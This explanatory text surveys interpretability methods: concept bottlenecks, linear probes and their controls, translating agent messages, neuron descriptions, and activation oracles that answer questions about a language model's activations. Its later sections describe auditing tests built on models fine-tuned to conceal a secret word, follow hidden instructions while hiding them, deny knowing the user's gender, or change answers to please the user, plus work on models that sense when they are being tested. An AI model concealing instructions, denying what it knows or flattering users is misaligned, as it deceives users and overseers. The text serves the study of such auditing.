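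SCoBots matched or beat the ordinary networks on all nine games tested, but the comparison favours them because people had removed concepts they considered irrelevant and, for some games, added rewards. On the skiing game, both the ordinary networks and SCoBots without this help did worse than random play. SCoBots also received almost error-free lists of objects, taken from the game's memory. When Delfosse and colleagues simulated a detector that missed 5% of objects and slightly misplaced the others, performance dropped noticeably in only one game, though these tests used neural networks in place of the trees.

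### Labelling fewer situations

A robot that learns its concepts from camera pictures needs someone to label those pictures, and reinforcement learning produces millions of them. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of labels by alternating between two phases. In the first, the agent acts in its environment and keeps a random selection of the pictures, which avoids long runs of nearly identical ones. Several concept predictors then classify each picture, and the annotator labels those with the most disagreement. If three of five predictors output "fragile" and two output "not fragile", the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. In the second phase, the concept predictor stays fixed while the agent learns to act on the predictor's scores.

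The cycle repeats because a better agent reaches new situations. On a pole-balancing task, an agent that went through only one round earned 53% of the best possible reward, while the full method earned 100%. The table compares the number of labels LICORICE used with the number used by an earlier method that labels every situation. Both methods came close to the best possible reward on all five tasks. The last column shows the results when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, supplied LICORICE's labels.

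| Task | Labels, earlier method | Labels, LICORICE | Reward with GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 4 million | 500 | under 25% |
| Finding a key and a door | 4 million | 300 | 83% |
| Avoiding moving obstacles | 1 million | 300 | 88% |
| Boxing | 15 million | 3,000 | under 25% |
| Pong | 10 million | 5,000 | under 25% |

The "human" labels came from the programs that ran the tasks, so they contained almost none of the errors a tired annotator would make. GPT-4o was bad at labelling concepts that were exact positions or speeds. In boxing, 82% of its labels were wrong. This result is from 2024, and newer models may label such pictures better.

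Ye and colleagues also tested corrections by randomly corrupting the concept scores, which greatly reduced the reward, and then restoring the true values one concept at a time. The reward rose with each restored concept. In the task with the key, correcting only the score for whether the door was open could change the agent's next move. Neither this test nor the experiments with SCoBots' scores involved people. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation, describes studying how useful such bottlenecks are to people as the most pressing next step.

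### When the concept list is too short

A bottleneck gives a stronger guarantee than an attached label if the named scores are the only input to the decision and the decision layer has learned from true concepts. Changing the "load fragile" score then affects the robot's speed in the way the layer learned for fragile loads. The foreman still can't be sure that the score is right or, as the Pong example shows, that the robot relies on a sensible concept. With soft scores and joint training, he knows only that something in the score affects the speed. An attached label might then be almost as useful to him for monitoring, and the network with attached labels was more accurate on the bird photographs.

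Even a strict bottleneck works well only if the list of concepts contains what the task requires. Havasi and colleagues measure this by a completeness score,

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x),

the information that the concepts give about the right answer, divided by the information that the concepts and the full input give together. Suppose half of the robot's loads are fragile and half are heavy, independently of each other, and each of the four combinations needs its own way of driving. The full input gives 2 bits of information about the right way to drive, and "load fragile" gives 1, so C is 0.5.

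Mahinpei and colleagues tested a soft model with an incomplete list of concepts. The model had to decide whether at least two of three quantities were positive, but it had named concepts for only two of them. A network given the true values of those two could reach an AUROC of 87.5%. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 99.9% because it had encoded the third quantity in the scores for the other two. An extra, unlabelled slot didn't reliably capture the missing information.

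Havasi and colleagues instead added unlabelled yes-or-no concepts to a hard model as a side channel. The side channel closed the accuracy gap with soft models, and correcting the named concepts still worked about as well as with a complete list, except when the bird model had only one or two groups of attributes. The model can also decide without the side channel, but it then loses the extra accuracy. Koh and colleagues had warned that a direct route from input to answer may duplicate a named concept, so that correcting the concept no longer fully controls its effect on the answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also counts such routes as a form of leakage, but notes that removing them can greatly reduce accuracy.

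For the warehouse robot, the designer could simply add "load heavy" to the list. The problem is harder for SCoBots in the game Ms. Pac-Man, because the agent has to find its way through a maze and a list of objects and distances doesn't describe the corridors.

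## Training a second network to map representations onto labels

Designers have to build a concept bottleneck into a system before they train it. If a robot is already in use, they can instead train a second network to translate its hidden vector into words.

### Fitting a probe

The simplest translator is a linear probe. The engineer freezes the robot's weights, lets it drive for a few days, and stores its hidden vector h at 10,000 moments. Each vector gets a label y, which is 1 if the aisle was blocked at that moment and 0 if it was clear. The probe turns a vector into a probability,

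p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

with one weight in w for each of the 256 numbers. Training chooses w and b to make the average cross-entropy as small as possible:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

Suppose a blocked aisle raises the 17th number in h from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowers the 203rd from 0.3 to −0.2. The probe's weights all start at zero, so p is 0.5 for every vector. Each example changes w in proportion to (y − p)h. One blocked and one clear aisle together change the 17th weight in proportion to 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4, and the 203rd in proportion to 0.5 × (−0.2) − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.25.

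A fragile load also raises the 17th number, so further training shifts weight to the 203rd. The probe might end up with a weight of 2 on the 17th number, a weight of −4 on the 203rd, and an offset b of −0.8. A blocked aisle gives 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 1.8, which σ converts to a probability of 86%. A clear aisle gives −1.8, or 14%. A clear aisle with a fragile load gives −0.2, or 45%, which is close to one half but still correctly below it.

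An accurate probe, like an accurate attached label, doesn't show that the robot uses the information, because this procedure doesn't involve the robot's actions. *Before the Choice* cites a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes accurately predicted properties that a model did not need for its task. Similarly, the medical probe of Basu and colleagues detected hazards that the model's answers missed.

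### What the probe may have learned by itself

A probe can also be accurate because it has learned the task itself. If some aisles are blocked almost every day, a probe could decode the robot's location from the hidden vector and memorise which locations are usually blocked. It would often predict "aisle blocked" correctly even if the vector encoded nothing about pallets.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this kind of memorising in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word, using the representations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus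 its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe did nearly as well on tags that ELMo could not have encoded, so its accuracy on real tags is weak evidence of what ELMo encodes. Comparing layers by selectivity can also give a different result from comparing them by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words.

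The control task used to measure selectivity is an odd standard of comparison, because it always gives a word the same tag, while in English "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the representations, and argues that this removes the need to tune the probe for selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation really encodes a property.

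Newer controls test for the particular shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when transplanted. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. A probe that detected only position would do equally well on real and shuffled labels. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

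### Removing or editing a direction

To find out whether the robot uses what a probe detects, the engineer has to change the hidden vector and watch what the robot does. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

is the hidden vector without its component in that direction. If the robot starts driving into pallets after this change, it seems to have been using the information.

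In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied a more thorough form of removal to BERT, a language model from Google. They removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's representations and measured the effect on its word predictions. A probe's accuracy in predicting a property did not correlate with how much BERT needed that property to predict words.

Removing a single direction from a representation can leave the information about the label in place. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives the example of a vector containing the same label twice, h = (y, y). If the probe uses the first number, removing that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can get the label from the second number without loss. Whether the network's behaviour changes depends only on which copy the rest of the network uses. Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking how deeply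 brackets are nested, and probes refitted after the removal recovered their original accuracy in every case checked.

Jiang then kept removing directions until no linear probe did better than chance, as Elazar and colleagues had done. In two pretrained models, this eliminated 71% and 89% of task accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated less than 3%. Some of these representations had looked irrelevant when Jiang removed only one direction. Even this method removes only information that a linear probe can find.

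*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested directions associated with a language model giving in and changing its answer. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, while removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Even the lowest score was statistically significant, so a significant score isn't enough to show that removing a direction will have an effect. But by Jiang's argument, the two null results don't show that those models made no use of the information.

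The most accurate probe may even find a direction that the model doesn't use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, probed Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, for the birth years of named people. To test a direction, they took the activation for someone born in, for example, the 1920s and replaced its component along that direction with the component for someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses the direction, the decade it predicts should move towards the 1980s. The errors in the table are mean squared errors, the first in standardised years and the second in decades.

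| How they found the direction | Error in predicting birth year | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with a penalty on large weights | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direct search for effective swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The swap error of 13.7 is the same as with no swap at all. The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. If the numbers in the activation are uncorrelated, the weight on each one is

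covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ the strength of the penalty, which is zero in ordinary regression. In the robot's case, the 17th number has a variance of 0.16 and a covariance of 0.2 with "aisle blocked", so its weight is 1.25. Suppose the 40th number hardly varies, with a variance of 0.000001, and has a covariance of 0.000005 by chance. Its weight is 5, so the probe's direction points mostly along a number that has nothing to do with aisles. With λ/n = 0.01, the two weights become about 1.2 and 0.0005.

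The table somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because Emneby and colleagues measured accuracy on the same 8,000 examples they used for fitting, and a probe with 4,096 weights can fit a good deal of noise in that many examples. They also chose the penalty that gave the best swaps. Still, the third row shows that an effective direction existed and that the most accurate probe did not find it.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

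In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues probed DeepMind's AlphaZero, a reinforcement-learning agent that plays chess better than any person. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it could not have picked up human concepts from human games. Its network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each.

The researchers took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores features such as king safety and the mobility of the pieces. They added 116 of their own, including forks and pins. Programs computed the value c of each concept in up to 100,000 training positions from human games, and a linear probe produced a prediction ĉ from the activations. For concepts with numerical values, the score on new positions was

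r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. A penalty kept most of the weights at zero, to stop the probe from working out complicated concepts by itself. For comparison, the researchers also trained probes on the raw board position and on random target values.

They repeated this for every layer and many stages of training. Stockfish's overall evaluation was hard to predict at first, but after 64,000 of the million training steps, r² exceeded 0.75 from about the tenth layer on. Probes for many concepts began to improve around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's opening play was also changing quickly. A second training run gave similar results.

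Some concepts became easier to predict from layer to layer, including whether the opponent threatened checkmate. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead. Other concepts, such as the difference in piece counts, were easiest to predict from an early layer and then became harder, perhaps because later layers no longer needed them. A few, many of them about pawns, could hardly be predicted from any layer. These low scores are ambiguous, because the penalty can hide a concept that is spread over many activations.

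In 12 positions, the probe's prediction of Stockfish's evaluation was far too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish leaves such exchanges to its search through future moves, so its evaluation doesn't have to account for them, but AlphaZero's network has to anticipate some of them. The label "Stockfish's evaluation" fitted the representation well in most positions, but poorly where the two programs work differently.

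McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation, so the network may encode something that merely accompanies a human concept. They also doubt that editing activations would easily establish causation, since an edit may push the network into states that never occur in play. In later work on AlphaZero, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers started from the network's own concepts and taught them to four grandmasters.

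### Translating messages by the beliefs they produce

A probe needs a correct label for every stored activation. Nobody can supply these labels for the codes that agents develop among themselves, because nobody understands both the code and a human language. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, had only recordings of agents playing a game with each other and of people playing the same game. They proposed that a message and a word mean the same thing if they give a listener the same belief about the sender's situation.

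The belief comes from Bayes' rule. After a message z, the probability of a situation x is proportional to p(z | x)p(x), meaning how often the sender uses z in that situation times how common the situation is. Andreas and colleagues compare the belief β from the message with the belief β′ from a word by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(β ‖ β′) = Σ β(x) log[β(x)/β′(x)],

which is zero if the beliefs are identical. They average this over the situations in which the message occurs, since the listener's own observations also affect what it believes.

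Suppose aisles are blocked half of the time, and the robot's message gives a listener the belief (0.9, 0.1), a 90% chance of "blocked" and 10% of "clear". Human drivers call out "blocked" in 40% of blocked aisles and 10% of clear ones, which gives the belief (0.8, 0.2). They call out "careful" in 60% of both, which gives (0.5, 0.5). The divergences are

- "blocked": 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037
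- "careful": 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368

or about 0.04 and 0.37 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. The better translation is "blocked". A conventional translation program would look for the word that people use most often in the situations where the robot sends its message. That word is "careful", at 60%, against 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 37% for "blocked", although "careful" tells the listener nothing about the aisle.

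Andreas and colleagues also prove a limit on how much translation can lower the expected reward. In a simplified game with one message and one action, the loss is at most √(2D) if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the listener picks the best action given its belief, and the average divergence is at most D. For the two words above, the limits are about 0.27 and 0.86.

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on three games. In two of them, a listener had to pick the correct colour or bird photograph from a pair. In the third, two drivers who could not see each other had to cross a map without colliding. The researchers recorded almost 400 driving games between people. To test a translation, they gave a listener the translated message and two situations the sender might have been in, and the listener had to choose which one the sender was in. A program trained on human data stood in for human listeners.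 It agreed with real people 83% of the time on colours and 77% on the other two games.

For colours and birds, matching beliefs worked better than choosing the most frequent word or a random one, in both directions. In the colour game, the simulated person did slightly better with the agents' translated messages than with human ones. Driving was much harder:

| Translation | Simulated person understands agent | Agent understands person | Driving games completed |
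|---|---|---|---|
| Random word or message | 50% | 50% | 64% |
| Most frequent match | 45% | 45% | 67% |
| Same belief | 57% | 61% | 67% |

Without translation, the simulated person understood people 77% of the time, and agents understood each other 85% of the time. Since guessing would be right 50% of the time, the translated driving messages gave the simulated person very little information. The last column comes from a separate test in which an agent had to avoid a recorded human driver.

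### Descriptions of single neurons

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, labelled individual neurons, the single numbers in an activation, with free text. Their system, MILAN, finds the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly and marks the regions responsible. A captioning network then proposes descriptions d of what these regions E have in common, and MILAN picks the one with the highest value of

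log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2.

The first term raises the score of descriptions that people would give of these regions, and the second lowers the score of descriptions that people would give of almost anything. At λ = 1 the formula is the pointwise mutual information between d and E, but that setting produced clumsy English. If a neuron responds to text on screens, people might describe its regions as "text" with a probability of 0.2 and as "text on screens" with a probability of 0.1, while across all neurons the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.001. At λ = 0.2 the scores are −1.01 for "text" and −0.92 for "text on screens", so the more specific description scores higher even though people would give it less often.

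The training data consisted of 60,000 descriptions, three for each of 20,000 neurons. Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's descriptions with human ones using BERTScore, which rates how similar two texts are in meaning. On four networks left out of training, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38. Choosing the most probable caption scored 0.27 to 0.34, and an older method with a fixed list of labels scored 0.21 to 0.25. MILAN's errors included calling brass instruments "noodle dishes" and describing a region's surroundings instead of the region.

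Hernandez and colleagues consider these scores a sanity check and put more weight on what people can do with the descriptions. They trained an image classifier on pictures, half of which had the correct answer written in a corner, and tested it on pictures with random words there. It was 58.8% accurate, compared with 69.9% on pictures without misleading text. MILAN labelled 300 of 1,024 neurons as responding to text. Deleting 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, whereas deleting neurons chosen in the same way from all 1,024 raised it by less than one point. They chose the number 13 partly by looking at the test results. Without doing so, they still gained 3.1 points, so the labels passed a modest version of the correction test.

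MILAN also found 142 neurons that responded to faces in networks trained on pictures with blurred faces, compared with 213 in networks trained on the unblurred pictures.

Later systems replaced the captioning network with a language model and gave it the activations themselves. *Neurons to Words* (Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger, 2025) turned the 1,568 first-layer activations of a small digit-recognition network into letters, from "z" for zero to "v" for very high, and fine-tuned language models to convert the letters into descriptions such as "3 shapes: 1 corner, 1 vertical, 1 checkerboard". MILAN describes what one neuron responds to across many images, while this method describes a whole layer's response to one image. But its training labels state which shapes are in the image, so a capable language model could learn to reconstruct the image from the letters and count the shapes itself. Hewitt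 and Liang identified the same problem in much smaller probes, and it also affects verbalizers that answer questions about activations.

### When the annotation and the listener disagree

MILAN's scores measure agreement with human annotation, while Andreas and colleagues match representations to labels by their effect on a listener. *Neural Babel*, a 2025 UniReps project that builds on the neuralese work, measured both. A speaker network sees five objects that differ in colour, shape and outline, some of them selected by a rule such as "blue" or "red and circle". It sends a vector of 12 numbers to a listener network, which decides whether each object was selected. The pair was right 99.56% of the time.

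The project then trained a third network to translate the vectors into rules of up to three words. It produced the exact annotated rule in 38.2% of cases, and a rule that selected the same objects as the annotated one in 43.2%. Many of the failures were not proper rules. Of the 61% of outputs that were proper rules, 70.8% selected the right objects.

Suppose the five objects are two blue circles and three red squares, and the annotated rule is "blue". If the translator outputs "circle", it counts as wrong under the annotation, but a listener who follows it picks exactly the right objects. There is no more reason here to think the vector means "blue" than "circle", because the speaker was shown only which objects were selected, not the rule, and both words fit them.

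A translation can also mislead when it leads the listener to the same action as the original message. Andreas and colleagues imagine a listener who must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" after hearing about a shape. The sender means a large hexagon, but the listener's language has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides. All few-sided shapes in the game are large, while many-sided ones come in both sizes. Translating "hexagon" as "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever but makes them believe, falsely, that the shape has few sides. Andreas and colleagues match beliefs because they want people to understand the system as well as work with it.

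Matching beliefs over many situations would also help to separate "blue" from "circle", since the two words select different objects when a blue square is present. An engineer could test this more directly by giving the trained listener the same vector together with a blue square and a red circle. If the listener accepts the square and rejects the circle, the vector works as "blue" for the listener, even if the translator or the annotation labels it differently.

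## Language models trained to answer questions about activations

Probes and MILAN answer only the questions their designers chose beforehand. Someone inspecting a language model may have a new question each time, such as which instructions the model is following or what it assumes about the user. Several groups have therefore trained verbalizers that take an activation and a question in plain English and write an answer.

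A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes an activation for each token. A mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to this activation, so the activation for the last token of a prompt can encode an instruction from the beginning.

### Questions with known answers

Training a verbalizer takes activations paired with correct answers, and nobody can read the answers off the numbers. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, which they first released in 2024, get around this by giving the model an instruction that fixes the answers:

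1. They put an instruction, such as "Imagine you are a pirate", in front of an ordinary question, such as "What color is the sky?" The model replies, "It be blue, matey."
2. Another language model writes questions whose answers follow from the instruction. For "How will the assistant speak?", the answer is "Like a pirate".
3. The researchers record the first model's activations from a middle layer, the 15th in their main experiments with Meta's Llama-3-8B.
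4. They insert these activations at the lowest layer of a second copy of the model, in place of some meaningless tokens, and add the question.
5. They fine-tune the copy to lower the loss −log p(answer | activations, question).

If the copy always received the activations for the instruction itself, it could learn to pick out the word "pirate" and ignore everything else. Pan and colleagues therefore sometimes withhold those activations and supply only those for the question about the sky, which still carry traces of the instruction through attention. Their dataset has 16,732 entries, covering goals, personas and information given to the model.

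In one test, the model had a hidden instruction to pretend to be one of 25 scientists. The verbalizer received only the activations for the user's messages and had to name the persona's most famous discovery, which GPT-4 then matched to a scientist. This approach was 18.7 percentage points more accurate than having GPT-4 identify the scientist from the text of the whole conversation without the instruction. With an easier list of 25 scientists, politicians and fictional characters, the advantage was only 2.7 points. An older method, which inserts activations into a copy of the model without further training, was at least 76 points less accurate than the trained verbalizer on both lists.

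Pan and colleagues also used the verbalizer to change the model. They chose a question and a desired answer, for example that an activation is not biased, and computed how to change the activation so that the verbalizer would be more likely to give that answer. They then adjusted the model's weights to produce that change. On a benchmark of stereotypes, this was the only method tested that produced a statistically significant reduction in bias. The verbalizer was therefore using at least some directions that affect the model's behaviour, which a probe can fail to do even when it is accurate.

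### A million varied examples

*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists generalisation among LatentQA's open problems. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested how far LatentQA verbalizers generalise and tried to improve them with more varied training data. They call a verbalizer trained to answer questions of any kind an activation oracle, and they trained theirs on about a million examples.

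| Training task | Examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | Which tokens came before or after these? |
| Classification | 336,000 | Is this sentiment positive? |
| Hidden instructions, from LatentQA | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? |

The first task needs no annotators, because any text supplies its own answers. To insert a recorded activation v, the researchers add it to the activation h that the oracle has computed for a placeholder token:

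h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, v shrinks by a factor of 20 before the addition, so activations from any source arrive at the same strength. Replacing h with v, as in LatentQA, had made the activations grow enormously during training, by a factor of up to 100,000.

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for four models and compared them with earlier methods on four auditing tasks. In each task, the auditor has to find a secret or an unwanted behavior that someone has fine-tuned into a model. They trained the oracles only on activations from the original models.

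- Secret word: each of 20 models gives hints about a word, such as "moon", but never uses it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model.
- Hidden instruction: a model obeys an instruction written in a computer code called base64 and doesn't reveal it. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the baseline.
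- User's gender: a model behaves as if it knew the user's gender but denies knowing it. Here too, the oracle did better than the earlier methods that look inside the model.
- Harmful training: six models have learned to give bad advice on medicine, money or extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between the activations of the original and the retrained model on an unrelated prompt, a request for a joke. A second language model used the oracle's answers to work out what had changed. It averaged 2 points out of 5, the same as with the earlier method. A score of 2 means that it found roughly the right topic.

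Methods that look only at a model's text are harder to beat. One such method lets the model continue a message beginning with "The secret is". The oracle did better than the best text-only method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks. Its advantage over the other methods is mainly convenience, since it needed one question and they needed up to four steps, tuned by hand for each task. However, the researchers wrote two versions of the question for each secret-keeping task and kept the better one.

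More varied training data usually helped. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and test, the oracle trained on all three kinds of data did best, and in the other two it was within the margin of error. Karvonen and colleagues also compared two training sets of 400,000 examples each and found that replacing 60% of the questions and answers with text-prediction examples improved most scores, even though it left fewer examples that resembled the tests. Still, an oracle trained on the LatentQA questions alone matched the best earlier methods on the three secret-keeping tasks, within the margin of error, though its results depended more on the training settings. On the gender task, it scored 91% with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best.

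### Newer oracles and a shared reader

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, made four changes to this recipe. They trained on text that the target model had written, improved the conversational questions, supplied activations from more layers and adjusted the injection formula. They describe the gains as marginal in capability but substantial in ease of use. They also released AObench, a collection of tests for oracles.

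A later oracle, described in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) and built on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, receives activations from every layer of the target model at its own corresponding layers. Its training data consists of questions about the user (37.5%), prediction of web text (37.5%), and predicting the target's next response or next step of reasoning (25%). Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a different kind of verbalizer, which is trained to write descriptions that another network can use to reconstruct the activation.

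All these oracles are copies of the model they read. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) instead uses one language model to read several others. The 17th number in one model's activations doesn't correspond to the 17th in another's, so a small network called an adapter translates each activation into vectors that the reading model can process like words. Training first adjusts only the adapter, so that the reading model can reconstruct the text that produced the activation. It then adjusts both the adapter and the reading model to answer questions about that text. To read another model, researchers can keep the trained reading model and train only a new adapter.

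The table shows how closely the answers matched the correct ones, measured by BERTScore. All the methods had to answer from a single activation.

| Verbalizer | Reading Qwen3-4B | Reading Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Universal verbalizer, target's own copy as reader | 0.344 | 0.379 |
| Universal verbalizer, Qwen3-4B as reader | – | 0.369 |
| Same, training only a new adapter | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| LatentQA | 0.327 | 0.370 |
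| Activation oracle | 0.234 | 0.362 |
| Untrained copy | −0.190 | −0.147 |

A reader therefore loses little accuracy when it reads another model's activations, and using a small reader on a large target can save computing time. Only the reader is "universal", because every model and every layer still needs its own adapter. The test texts were also short, at most 64 tokens, and the questions were about their content. High scores show that the activation encodes the text and that the reader can recover it.

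### Restating the text

An engineer inspecting a model's activations usually has its input text already. Suppose a language model controls a warehouse robot, and its input includes the sentence "There is a pallet in aisle 4." A verbalizer reads the activations and answers "aisle blocked". It may have found the model's own conclusion, or it may have recovered the words "pallet" and "aisle 4" and drawn the conclusion itself. The second possibility, called text inversion, would give the same answer even if the model had not inferred that the pallet was in the way.

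*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether existing benchmarks can distinguish information available from outside a model from privileged information, which can be learned only by inspecting the model's internal states. One benchmark, which Pan and colleagues had also used, consists of questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. An ordinary Llama model given only the text and the question was right 64% of the time on average, the same as a LatentQA verbalizer reading the activations. With Mistral's Ministral model, the text-only approach scored 68% and the verbalizer 61%.

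They then did text inversion deliberately, by training a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. They gave the reconstructions to an ordinary Llama model along with the questions, and its average over the six kinds of fact was again about 64%. It was better than the verbalizer at naming a dish's country (59% against 45%) and worse at naming an athlete's sport (76% against 84%). A verbalizer could therefore reach the same score by reconstructing the text, so a high score on this benchmark is not evidence that it does anything more. The result doesn't prove that the LatentQA verbalizer works this way.

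### Answering from its own knowledge

A verbalizer is itself a language model that has learned many facts about the world. If it labels an activation for "Italy" with "euro", the fact may come from the verbalizer rather than the target model. To tell these sources apart, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues fine-tuned target models on invented people, so that only the target had learned the facts. The verbalizer had to name things such as a person's country and favourite food from the target's activations for a prompt about that person.

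This dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the first, people's attributes fit the stereotypes suggested by their names, and the LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. In the second, the attributes were shuffled among the people, and the figure fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers agreed better with the original, stereotyped facts than with the shuffled ones the target had learned, as they would if it were recovering the name and guessing from it. In the third, the people and their attributes were made up, and the verbalizer got nothing right.

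Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, teaching the made-up facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, because the target had no such facts to encode. The verbalizer scored between 12% on countries and 45% on foods. Some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values in this experiment. But the verbalizer could only have learned those values from its own training, so even the lucky guesses did not come from reading the target.

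Karvonen and colleagues had answered this criticism using their own reconstruction of the shuffled dataset. Their oracles received the activations for "My name is" followed by a person's name. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training data. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the kind of training data made no clear difference for that model. The secret-word task also supports their reply, because the word appears in neither the prompt nor the oracle's training on the target. These results show that the oracles' answers contain some privileged information.

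It is hard to judge how much information a model could recover from the activations. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not encode the facts reliably. If so, 14% might be closer to the maximum than it looks. On a related dataset, linear probes reached only 25%.

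### Vague answers and confident errors

Auditors would want oracles to answer questions about a model's mistakes and motives. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a conference paper from 2026, tried the public oracles for Qwen3 on such questions. Many answers were too vague to be wrong, and when the questions demanded something specific, the oracles often made it up with confidence. On three tasks where nearby text could not help, they did no better, or hardly better, than chance:

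- Before the model had written the answer to an arithmetic problem, the oracle had to predict it. It gave the same few numbers whatever the problem.
- The model sometimes changed its answer to please the user and then justified it without mentioning the user. The oracle could not reliably distinguish this reasoning from honest reasoning.
- The model worked on a logic puzzle that lacked a necessary piece of information. The oracle could not identify what was missing.

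The first result may also have occurred because the model had not computed the answer before it started to write, so there was nothing to read. The second is harder to explain this way, because the text had been chosen so that the user's preference changed the answer.

The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. But when the researchers edited the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason to stop, they found that most of the correct answers repeated keywords from just before the point where the activations were taken. On topics that Chinese models avoid, the oracles seemed to answer mostly from their own knowledge. They were better at noticing a slight artificial push to the activations before it affected the text, and at choosing the right explanation from a list.

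Karvonen and colleagues had warned that their oracles often guess wrong and are not trained to express doubt. The conference paper describes the problems as fixable, and the changes by Bauer and colleagues address both invented and vague answers. The form of a question can also cause errors. An oracle that tends to answer "no" can look useless even if it assigns "yes" a higher probability when "yes" is correct than when it is not. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) therefore asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in a test or in real use, and compares the probabilities of the two answers. It also asks with the options in either order, in case the oracle favours the last one.

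An oracle can mislead by omitting a concept as well as by giving a wrong answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an activation can contain a concept that an oracle cannot put into words, and studies fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If an auditor asks whether a model is hiding something and the oracle answers "no", the model may still be hiding something that the oracle cannot report.

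### Separating reading from guessing

Hewitt and Liang's random tags detect when a probe memorises. A verbalizer needs several controls because it has more ways to answer correctly without using the activation.

| Change to the test | What it suggests if the answers stay the same |
|---|---|
| Leave out the activations, or insert those of an unrelated text | The question and the verbalizer's own knowledge were enough |
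| Give an ordinary language model the text in place of the activations | The activations add nothing to the text |
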